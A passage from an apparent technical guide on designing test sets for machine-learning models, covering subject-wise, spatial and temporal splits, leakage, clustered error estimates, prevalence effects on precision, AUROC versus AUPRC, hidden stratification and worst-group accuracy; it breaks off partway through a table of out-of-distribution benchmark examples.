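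Little argues more convincingly that a better split can't repair a badly collected dataset. If all the healthy subjects are younger than the ill ones, a model can diagnose by age and still pass a subject-wise test, because the held-out people follow the same pattern. He suggests running both kinds of split and looking for the cause of any discrepancy. Varoquaux warns against holding out one person at a time, since each test set is then too small to measure errors well, and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. Saeb and his co-authors did not change their position on the main question, and said they would like to bet against the shares of any start-up that relied on record-wise tests for diagnosis.

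All three parties accept that some models should train on earlier records from the people they are tested on. If a model tracks a known patient's illness, the test set should contain that patient's later records. A random split would be wrong here too, because the model would train on some records made after the ones it is tested on.

The choice of split depends on whether the model will have labelled records from the same person when doctors use it, not on whether the task is called diagnosis or prognosis. Papers disagree about which split suits each task. Saeb and colleagues recommend subject-wise splits for diagnosis and splits by time for prognosis, while *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) suggests record-wise splits for diagnosis at a given visit and subject-wise splits for prognosis.

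### Forest maps and the dispute over distance

Mapmakers face the same problem with places. They measure something at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict it from satellite images and climate data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. Nearby sites tend to be alike, which is called spatial autocorrelation.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. They took data from inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa and averaged biomass over squares one kilometre wide. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict biomass from 36 satellite and environmental variables.

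Under a random ten-fold split, the model's R² was 0.53. (R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured values, so 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.) Dividing the squares into 44 geographical clusters and holding out one cluster at a time lowered R² to 0.14. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, not much better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere.

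They then tested single squares after removing all training data within a certain distance. With nothing removed, R² was about 0.50. It was about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away, and almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. A second model, given only the latitude and longitude of each square, did about as well as the first at every distance. The satellite and climate variables seem to have helped mainly by indicating where each square was, and another model could use them alone to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres.

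Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that such tests can be much too pessimistic. Once a map exists, its error at each location is fixed. If a surveyor picks test locations at random from the whole mapped area, the average error at those locations is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error. Some test locations will be close to training sites, but on average their share will match the share of the whole map that is close to training sites.

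To test their argument, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so that the correct value was known everywhere. They drew 500 training sites in three ways (on a regular grid, at random, and in clusters), estimated each model's error with several methods, and compared the estimates with its actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times.

| Test method | Training sites on a grid or at random | Training sites in clusters |
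|---|---|---|
| Fresh random sample of the mapped area | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random cross-validation | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Spatial cross-validation | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |

The method that gave the most pessimistic estimate removed all training data within 350 kilometres of each test site. A circle of that radius covers about a quarter of the study area, so the test measured how well the model predicts across large gaps that were rare in the real map.

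### Interpolation or extrapolation

Both teams find that random splits are too optimistic when the training sites are clustered, as they were in central Africa, where large unsampled areas lay between dense groups of plots. They differ over the remedy because a map can contain two different tasks. Near its training sites, a model interpolates across small gaps between known values, but far from them it extrapolates, and the known values help little. A random split of clustered data tests mostly interpolation, while a split into large geographical blocks tests mostly extrapolation.

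The right score depends on how much of each task the map requires. As a rough illustration, take the central African errors of 56.5 tonnes per hectare for squares near the training data and 77.5 for distant ones. If 90% of a map is near the training data, its overall error is about 59 tonnes. If only 20% is near, the error is about 74. (These figures average the squared errors and then take the root.)

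Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, turn this idea into a method. They measure the distance from every location on the map to the nearest training site, then choose folds so that the distances between test and training sites have a similar distribution. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an earlier version that tests one site at a time and removes neighbouring training sites until the two distributions match. The result is close to a random split when the training sites cover the map evenly, and close to a spatial split when the map extends far beyond them.

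When Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon simulation with four layouts of training sites, this method gave reliable estimates in three of them. In the fourth, the model had to predict for an entirely new region, and even the distance-matched and spatial tests overestimated its accuracy, because no arrangement of the old data could reproduce conditions that occurred only in the new region. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting both the map and its stated accuracy to places whose climate and other inputs resemble the training data.

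Other advice on spatial splits is easier to understand in light of the model's intended use. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) concludes that estimates are best when test and training data are far enough apart that no spatial dependence remains. This separation suits a model meant for distant places. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) warns that spatial tests can understate performance when the model only has to interpolate.

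The choice of split can also change which models look good. In *Nonlinear and inequality-related heterogeneity in green cooling across Chinese urban agglomerations*, Zhang, Yang and Ouyang (2026) trained a separate model of surface temperature for each of five urban regions. Under random splits, R² ranged from 0.33 to 0.70, and the Chengdu–Chongqing model ranked first. When they held out spatial blocks, average R² ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, and the Chengdu–Chongqing model ranked fourth with 0.15. They conclude that the models are better for describing patterns within the regions than for predicting in unseen parts of them.

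### Splits by time

A model that predicts the future should be trained on earlier data and tested on later data. With a random split, a model that forecasts Tuesday's sales may have been trained on Monday's and Wednesday's, so the test measures how well it fills gaps rather than how well it forecasts.

A cut-off date between training and test data isn't always enough, because a training label may depend on events after that date. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether patients will return within 30 days of discharge, and the test period starts on 1 January. The label for a patient discharged on 20 December depends on what happens up to 19 January, so nobody could have known it when making a prediction on 1 January. If the same patient also has a record in the test set, both labels may depend on the same return visit. The team should drop December's discharges from the training data,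 leaving a gap at least as long as the period that determines the label.

The gap can also arise because models can become less accurate as they age. If the hospital retrains its model once a year, the model will be up to twelve months old in use, and a test on the first week of January will probably make it look too good. The team should test on a full year and report accuracy by month. It can also repeat this with several cut-off dates, since any single year may be unusual.

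A model can be less accurate on later data because its training data has no examples from nearby dates, or because patients or procedures have changed. The team doesn't need to separate these causes to forecast performance, since the model will face both. To find the cause, the team can compare the result with a test on held-out patients from the training period.

Splitting by time can put the same patient's records in both the training and test sets. The model may then predict the later records better because it was trained on the earlier ones. That is fine for a clinic with regular patients, but if the claim is about new patients next year, the test set should contain only later records from people who are absent from the training data.

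### Near-duplicates

Some clusters have no identifier such as a patient number. For example, a photographer takes five pictures of the same bird within a second, or several newspapers print the same agency report with different headlines. A random split divides some of these clusters between the training and test sets.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 test images have near-copies in the training data. If a model is right on 99% of those and 85% of the others, it scores 89.2% overall, about four points higher than its accuracy on new images.

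To find near-duplicates, a team can first search for exact matches, then compute a similarity score between examples and inspect the closest pairs by eye. If example A resembles B and B resembles C, all three should go on the same side of the split. The team should also split the data before making altered copies for training, such as rotated or cropped images. Otherwise one version of a picture may end up in the training set and another in the test set.

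But removing every near-duplicate can make the test too hard. A spam filter will receive many slightly altered copies of messages in its training data, so a realistic test should include some. Splitting the data by date would probably keep about the right number.

### A taxonomy of leakage

Sharing people, places or near-copies between training and test data is only one way to leak information. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage errors from published research into eight types, in three groups.

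| Group | Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | A team reports accuracy on its training data |
| | Preprocessing on both sets together | A team fills in missing values with averages that include test patients |
| | Feature selection on both sets together | A team picks the genes that best match the diagnosis in all patients, then splits the data |
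| | Duplicates | The same X-ray appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | A feature that stands in for the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from a prescription for blood-pressure drugs |
| Test data not drawn from the distribution of interest | Temporal leakage | A forecasting model trains on data from after the test date |
| | Dependence between training and test examples | One patient has records in both sets |
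| | Sampling bias in the test set | A team leaves out borderline cases |

The last group counts as leakage only in a broader sense than usual. Leaving out borderline cases passes no information to the model, but it makes the score a poor guide to performance in use.

Leakage during feature selection is easy to overlook because the model never trains on the test examples. With thousands of genes and a few dozen patients, some genes will match the diagnosis by chance. If researchers choose genes using every patient's diagnosis, they keep the ones that happen to match in the test patients as well. Wilimitis and Walsh therefore advise selecting features, scaling the data and filling in missing values anew in each round of cross-validation, using only the training folds.

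Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and their online list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only errors that somebody looked for and found, so they don't show how common leakage is in science as a whole. As a case study, Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers on predicting civil wars, some of which claimed that complex models were far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

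### How many examples is a cluster worth?

Examples within a test set can depend on one another even when the training and test data are perfectly separated. Suppose a test set has n records in clusters of m records each, such as m records from each patient. Let ρ be the correlation between the model's errors on two records from the same cluster. Then ρ is 0 if those errors are unrelated, and 1 if the model always gets all of a cluster's records right or all of them wrong.

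With independent records, the variance of the average error is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance for one record. With clusters, each record also varies together with m − 1 others, and each of those pairings adds ρσ² to the sum. The variance of the average becomes

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative.

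For 1,000 records from 50 patients, with 20 records each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The records give about as much precision as 149 independent ones. At 95% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Patients | Records per patient | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
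| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 30.7 | 33 | 7.5 points |

Collecting more records from the same patients soon stops helping. However many records each patient contributes, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of patients divided by ρ, which is about 167 for 50 patients and ρ = 0.3. Doubling the number of patients doubles that limit.

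The tumour dataset's final test set, with 85,054 patches from only ten slides, is an extreme case. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the patches would give about as much information as 200 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, rather than the 0.2 points we would get by treating the patches as independent. Even the larger margin would only account for the choice of slides at one hospital.

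Clusters matter for rare failures too. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 independent records, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3%. If the records instead come from 50 patients, the data provide no way to estimate ρ, because there are no errors to correlate. Counting patients rather than records is safer, and gives an upper limit of about 6% on the share of patients for whom the model would fail at least once in a similar set of records.

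### Clustered standard errors

The design effect is handy for planning a test, but real clusters differ in size and nobody knows ρ in advance. Once the scores are in, a tester can calculate a clustered standard error directly:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (sᵢ − s̄) )² ]

Here sᵢ is the score on example i, s̄ is the average score, and c runs over the clusters. The inner sum adds up the differences between a cluster's scores and the average before the formula squares the total. Differences on opposite sides of the average largely cancel, but if a cluster's scores all lie on the same side, the differences accumulate and the standard error grows. An approximate 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 standard errors.

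In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) applies this formula to tests of language models. Many reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get most of its questions wrong. Miller reports that on some popular benchmarks the clustered standard error is more than three times the ordinary one.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions each, and a model gets every question right on 80 passages and every question wrong on the other 20. Its accuracy is 80%. The ordinary formula treats the 1,000 questions as independent and gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The clustered formula gives 4 points, the same as for a test with 100 independent questions.

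A tester comparing two models on the same questions should apply the formula to the difference between their scores on each question. If both models score poorly on the same passages, much of the clustering cancels out in these differences.

With only ten or twenty clusters, the formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because it estimates the variation between clusters from so few of them. It also can't correct a biased score. If the training data include the test patients, a clustered standard error can make the interval reflect sampling uncertainty more accurately, but the score itself remains biased.

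### Choosing the unit to hold out

The choice of what to hold out starts from the written claim about how people will use the model:

1. List everything that could link two examples, such as a person, a place, a device, a date, a document or a common original.
2. Mark the links that will be missing in use, such as the patient, or the whole hospital if the model will move to new ones.
3. Keep all examples with a marked link on the same side of the split.
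4. Make the split before any scaling, feature selection or filling in of missing values.
5. Check that the distances in space or time between test and training data resemble those the model will face.
6. Calculate the margin of error by cluster, using the broadest unit that will be new in use.

A large drop in the score when the team holds out a broader unit, such as patients instead of records, suggests that the original split was too easy. The drop doesn't prove that the broader unit is right, but the team should be able to explain it. Another sign is a score that barely depends on how many people or places the training data cover. In the motion data, the record-wise error was already about 2% with two people, which is implausibly low for a model meant to work on people it hasn't seen.

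A team can also train a model using only the variable suspected of linking the training and test data. Ploton and colleagues did this with coordinates, including for a published world map of soil worms. The original model for that map had an R² of 0.86 under a random split, and a model given only latitude and longitude reached 0.80. If a patient number or a scanner's serial number predicts the answer nearly as well as the full model does, the full model may be scoring well by recognizing where the data came from.

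Checking a model's remaining errors for patterns, such as neighbouring sites with similar mistakes, is common but much less useful. Ecography's *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations* points out that a model can absorb spatial structure through predictors that vary across space, so that its errors show no pattern. The central African model passed this check under the random split.

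A split can also be too hard. If the held-out blocks contain climates or age groups missing from the remaining training data, the model has to extrapolate to them. If the finished model will train on all of them, it won't have to extrapolate this way in use, and smaller blocks or more folds would give a fairer estimate.

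## Choosing the class and subgroup proportions of the test set

After choosing which patients, places or dates to hold out, a team has to decide how many examples of each kind to test on. Many test sets are balanced, with as many positive examples as negative ones. But the event a detector looks for is often rare in use, and a balanced test can then badly underestimate the share of alarms that will be false.

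### Precision at low prevalence

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and 95% specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag). On a balanced test set of 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people, it flags 900 of the ill and 50 of the healthy. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 900/950, or about 95%.

Suppose a clinic uses the model on 100,000 people, of whom 1% are ill. It flags 900 of the 1,000 ill people and 4,950 of the 99,000 healthy ones, so its precision is 15%. If only 0.1% are ill, it flags 90 ill people and 4,995 healthy ones, and its precision is 1.8%.

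To get the general formula, write s for sensitivity, c for specificity and π for prevalence, the share of people who are ill. A fraction sπ of all people are ill and flagged, and a fraction (1 − c)(1 − π) are healthy and flagged. Therefore

precision = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

Thinking in odds is sometimes easier. The odds that an alarm is correct are the odds of illness, π/(1 − π), multiplied by s/(1 − c), which is 18 for this detector. At 0.1% prevalence the odds of illness are 1 to 999, so half the alarms would be correct only if the multiplier were 999. With 90% sensitivity, that requires a false-alarm rate of 0.09% instead of 5%.

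| Measure | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.95% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| F1 score | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Accuracy rises slightly as the detector becomes less useful, and at 0.1% prevalence a detector that never raises an alarm would beat it with 99.9%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes it in terms of prevalence:

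F1 = 2 / {2 + [(1 − c)(1 − π)/π + 1 − s]/s}

The term (1 − π)/π grows as the event becomes rarer, which is why F1 falls.

Sensitivity depends only on the ill people in the test set and specificity only on the healthy ones, so changing the ratio of ill to healthy people changes neither. This assumes pure label shift, meaning that the inputs within each class stay the same, but in medicine they often change. If a team recruits only volunteers without symptoms as its healthy people, the detector will probably raise more false alarms in a clinic, where healthy patients have coughs and old scars.

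### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall curves

Most detectors return a score, which counts as an alarm if it is above a chosen threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, 1 − c, at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the prevalence.

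The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, also called recall. Random guessing gives an area under the curve (AUPRC) equal to the prevalence. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier's average precision, the usual approximation to the AUPRC, is 0.918 at 50% prevalence and 0.463 at 5%.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC curves can mislead readers when positives are rare. In their small example, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 0.6 on both a balanced dataset and one with three negatives per positive, but precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33. Many researchers have drawn the stronger conclusion that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models whenever positives are rare.

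McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, call this conclusion wrong. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

Their argument starts by writing the two areas in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive example, and FPR(t) the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t. Then

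AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / Pr(score > t)]

The only difference that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides by Pr(score > t), the share of all examples that score above t. This share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC gives much more weight to false alarms among the top scores.

Suppose a model ranks ten cases, and the two positives come second and fifth. Its AUROC is 0.75 and its average precision is 0.45. Moving either positive up one place raises AUROC to 0.81. But average precision rises to 0.70 if the positive in second place moves up, and only to 0.50 if the one in fifth place does.

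Which of these improvements matters more depends on how people will use the model, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for tasks like choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives ranked near the top waste money. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, where the worst mistake is giving a cancer a low score, and for models whose use is not yet known.

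They also object to AUPRC on fairness grounds. If positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction to the ranking that raises AUPRC most will tend to be in the group where positives are common. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. The theorem behind this assumes perfect calibration in the low-prevalence group, and results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups' prevalences were similar.

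Other researchers mostly accept the mathematics but disagree about what to report. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, agree that imbalance doesn't inflate AUROC. They tested the assumption behind this with a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind its target. Sampling more or fewer negatives at random changed AUPRC but not AUROC. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same. A team can therefore inflate AUROC by filling its test set with easy negatives.

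For users who care only about the top scores, Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial area under the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) rejects both partial areas and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), because they mix the quality of the ranking with an unstated judgement about how much each kind of error matters. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) includes a rescaled precision-recall area meant to correct for prevalence, but warns that it can be undefined for small samples with few positives.

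Two recent papers still prefer measures that depend on precision. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) tests a detector for a rare heart condition and chooses models by average precision, because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list. It also reports AUROC, and warns that average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different prevalences. McDermott and colleagues would probably object to choosing models by average precision if missed cases are worse than false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for tasks that must limit the share of detections that are false, since a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when negatives are common.

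The area under a curve cannot show whether a detector is worth using. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC and calibration alongside a measure such as net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by their relative harm. In their example, surgeons deciding how to operate on ovarian tumours accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour they treat.

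If nine false alarms do as much harm as one detected case does good, the detector from the start of this section has a net benefit of 900 − 4,950/9 = 350 detected cases per 100,000 people at 1% prevalence. At 0.1%, its net benefit is 90 − 4,995/9 = −465, which is worse than not using it, even though its AUROC is the same at both prevalences.

### Oversampling rare cases and weighting them back

A test set with the same proportions as deployment gives the right precision directly, but it contains few rare cases. If 0.1% of people are ill, a random sample of 10,000 people contains about ten who are ill. If the detector finds nine of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

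A better plan is to include extra rare cases on purpose and correct for this in the calculation. The team divides the deployment distribution into groups called strata, such as tumour and clean patches. Let W_h be the known share of stratum h in use. The team draws n_h examples at random from each stratum, calculates the average loss ℓ̄_h within it, and combines the averages using the deployed shares:

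R̂ = Σ_h W_h ℓ̄_h

If the examples are independent, the variance of this estimate is

Var(R̂) = Σ_h W_h² σ_h² / n_h

where σ_h² is the variance of the loss within stratum h. For zero-one loss with error rate p_h, σ_h² is p_h(1 − p_h).

Classifier B from the first section has a 4% miss rate and an 8% false-alarm rate. Its average loss is 0.116 when tumour makes up 5% of patches and a miss counts as 20 false alarms, and the team wants to show that the loss is below 0.15. We assume that the team can label 2,000 independent patches and that the measured error rates match the true ones.

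| Test set | Tumour patches | Clean patches | Margin for average loss | Margin for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed proportions | 100 | 1,900 | ±0.040 | ±1.2 points |
| Balanced, then weighted | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.020 | ±1.6 points |

With the deployed proportions, the interval for the loss reaches 0.156, so the test doesn't support the claim. With the balanced set, the interval reaches 0.136, and the same number of labels is enough to support it. But the balanced set gives a less precise estimate of accuracy, because most patches in use are clean and the balanced set has fewer of them. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when n_h is proportional to W_h σ_h. For the loss, that means about 860 tumour patches and 1,140 clean ones, which is hardly better than an even split.

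Weights can also correct precision. Each example gets a weight equal to its stratum's share of the data in use divided by that stratum's share of the test set. In the balanced set, the weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for tumour patches and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for clean ones. Classifier B makes 960 correct detections and 80 false alarms, so its raw precision is 92%. With the weights applied, its precision is 96/(96 + 152), or 39%.

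Weighting has limits:

- The examples in each stratum have to be a random sample of that stratum. If a pathologist picks textbook tumours, the measured sensitivity will be too high, and no weight on the tumour class as a whole can fix it.
- The deployed shares have to be right. If tumour makes up 10% of patches instead of 5%, classifier B's loss is 0.152 and the claim is false. A team that doesn't know the shares has to estimate them, which a later section covers.
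- Common cases still matter. If a detector with 90% sensitivity raises no false alarms on 1,000 healthy people, the rule of three allows a false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%. At 0.1% prevalence, its precision could then be as low as 23%.

Instead of weighting the test set, one can resample it to match the proportions expected in deployment. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, which describes a competition to find early cancerous changes in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a gullet condition that raises the risk of cancer. Their test set had 3,232 images with such changes and 23,176 without, so about one image in eight was abnormal. They expected about one in a hundred to be abnormal in routine check-ups, so in each of 1,000 rounds they kept all the normal images and drew only enough abnormal ones for a ratio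 of 1 to 100.

Jaspers and colleagues scored models partly on precision at the threshold at which a model detects 90% of abnormal images. Van Calster and colleagues would object that fixing the sensitivity ignores how much harm each kind of error does. In the development phase, one team had an AUROC of 0.78 but a precision of 1%, about what it would have got by flagging every image. Another team had an AUROC of 0.83 and a precision of 1.5%. Precision was also low for most of the 11 teams that reached the final test. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Jaspers and colleagues resampled single images rather than patients.

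### How an average hides weak groups

Even a correctly weighted average barely reflects accuracy on small groups. A model that is 95% accurate on 97% of patients and 60% accurate on the other 3% is still 94% accurate overall.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) looked for such groups in X-ray datasets. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that one label, such as "lung cancer", covers several visibly different conditions that nobody has labelled separately.

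Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing a model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. He labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

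About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so they dominated the overall score. But patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. A hospital would want the model to find untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones, and 0.77 is a much better estimate of its performance on those than 0.87.

A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Both drops were statistically significant, but with only 38 subtle fractures, the margin of error on the 90.0% is about ten points either way.

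In a third dataset, which labels X-rays of limbs as normal or abnormal, AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the joint-disease cases were labelled abnormal, so labelling errors may explain some of this gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the gap matters clinically, since joint disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

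### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a common way to summarise a model's performance on weak groups. It is the lowest accuracy on any predefined group, min_g a_g, where a_g is the accuracy on group g. Researchers who study spurious features usually define a group as a combination of a class and a feature, such as cats with collars.

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces an image dataset with 16 such groups. A model with ordinary training was 29.3% accurate on its worst group and 96.0% accurate on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Training with balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 69.9% but lowered the average to 79.1%. Models also show a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a dataset of online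 comments discussed in the next section.

The measured minimum is noisy because the worst group is often small. It is also biased downwards because, with many groups, at least one will probably score low by chance, and that low score can become the minimum. In symbols, E[min_g â_g] ≤ min_g a_g, where â_g is the measured accuracy on group g and a_g is its true accuracy.

The bias can be large. The table gives the average of the lowest measured group accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 90% on every group.

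| Number of groups | 50 examples per group | 500 examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 86.5% |

A model can therefore look worse just because a team tested it on more groups. A comparison between two models is fair only if it uses the same groups and examples for both.

To remove the bias, a team can use half of the test data to find the worst group and the other half to measure that group's accuracy. The second score is an unbiased estimate for that group, though another group might be worse. The team can also report an interval for every group, widened to allow for the number of groups. With 20 groups, a simple correction multiplies each standard error by 3.02 instead of 1.96. Even without the correction, a group needs about 380 independent examples for a margin of error of three points at 90% accuracy, so small groups usually need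 oversampling.

The same noise affects developers who use worst-group accuracy to choose a model. Joshi and colleagues report that poorly chosen training settings can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%, so developers need validation data to choose well. But Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that validation sets with very few minority examples made the choice unreliable.

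### Groups that nobody labelled

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone thought to define. Hospitals record age and sex, but they may not record whether a chest drain is visible. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups where medical models fail often don't match the available records.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. In the first, experts list and label the important subtypes in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. In the second, experts look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but a rare group may contribute too few mistakes to stand out. In the third, a program clusters the test images by the model's internal representation of them, and an expert inspects the clusters with the most errors.

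Clustering worked well for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It failed on the limb X-rays, where joint disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, though joint disease accounted for 43% of abnormal images overall.

Recent evidence is also mixed. Delzer and Bender tested a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. It worked poorly when the spurious feature was complex or the minority group was very small, and errors on small groups are the hardest to see in an average. Joshi and colleagues tested three training methods that infer groups automatically. When the spurious feature took longer to learn, worst-group accuracy fell from 63.5% to 55.8% for one method and from 66.3% to 62.2% for another, and it rose slightly for the third. These results are only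 indirect evidence of how well the methods infer groups, because they measure the accuracy of models trained on the inferred groups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason for the failures. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine takes the picture. The network's internal representation may then contain little of that variation, so clusters based on the representation can miss it even if it still affects accuracy. The paper proposes an alternative method, so its account of the existing methods' weaknesses may be biased.

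When a team picks a cluster for its high error rate, the measured rate will overstate the true one, for the same reason that the measured minimum is too low. Before reporting the cluster as a weak group, the team should describe it in words that others can apply, such as "no visible drain", and measure the model's error rate on new examples that fit the description.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

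The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon regulate the make-up of test sets for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting of use. Developers must check the data for possible biases and gaps.

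The article sets no minimum group size and no required accuracy for any group. It also does not specify whether an oversampled test set counts as representative. The reference to appropriate statistical properties seems to allow one, especially if the developer documents the proportions in deployment and the weights.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

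## Building a real out-of-distribution test set

Weighting can correct a test set's proportions, but it can't supply cases that the test set lacks. If doctors will use a model at hospitals that supplied no training data, the team needs test examples from hospitals like those. Building such a test set takes four steps:

1. Name the shift expected in use.
2. Hold out whole domains that differ from the training data in that way.
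3. Keep other shifted domains for choosing between models.
4. Choose a fair in-distribution score to compare with the result.

### Naming the shift

A claim that a model is "robust" is too vague to test. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that no model can generalise to data that are nothing like its training data, and that a model can rarely handle every solvable shift at once. Robustness to one shift is also weak evidence of robustness to another. Koh and colleagues cite models that work on corrupted images but not on images from a different dataset, and a training method that helps on a standard image dataset but makes results worse on satellite images.

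The expected shift determines what to hold out, and the intended use determines how to score the result. These four examples come from the WILDS benchmark:

| Intended use | What the test holds out | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in pictures from newly installed cameras | Whole cameras | F1 averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones |
| Predict how new kinds of molecule behave in laboratory tests | Whole groups of molecules with a similar structure | Average precision over 128 laboratory tests |
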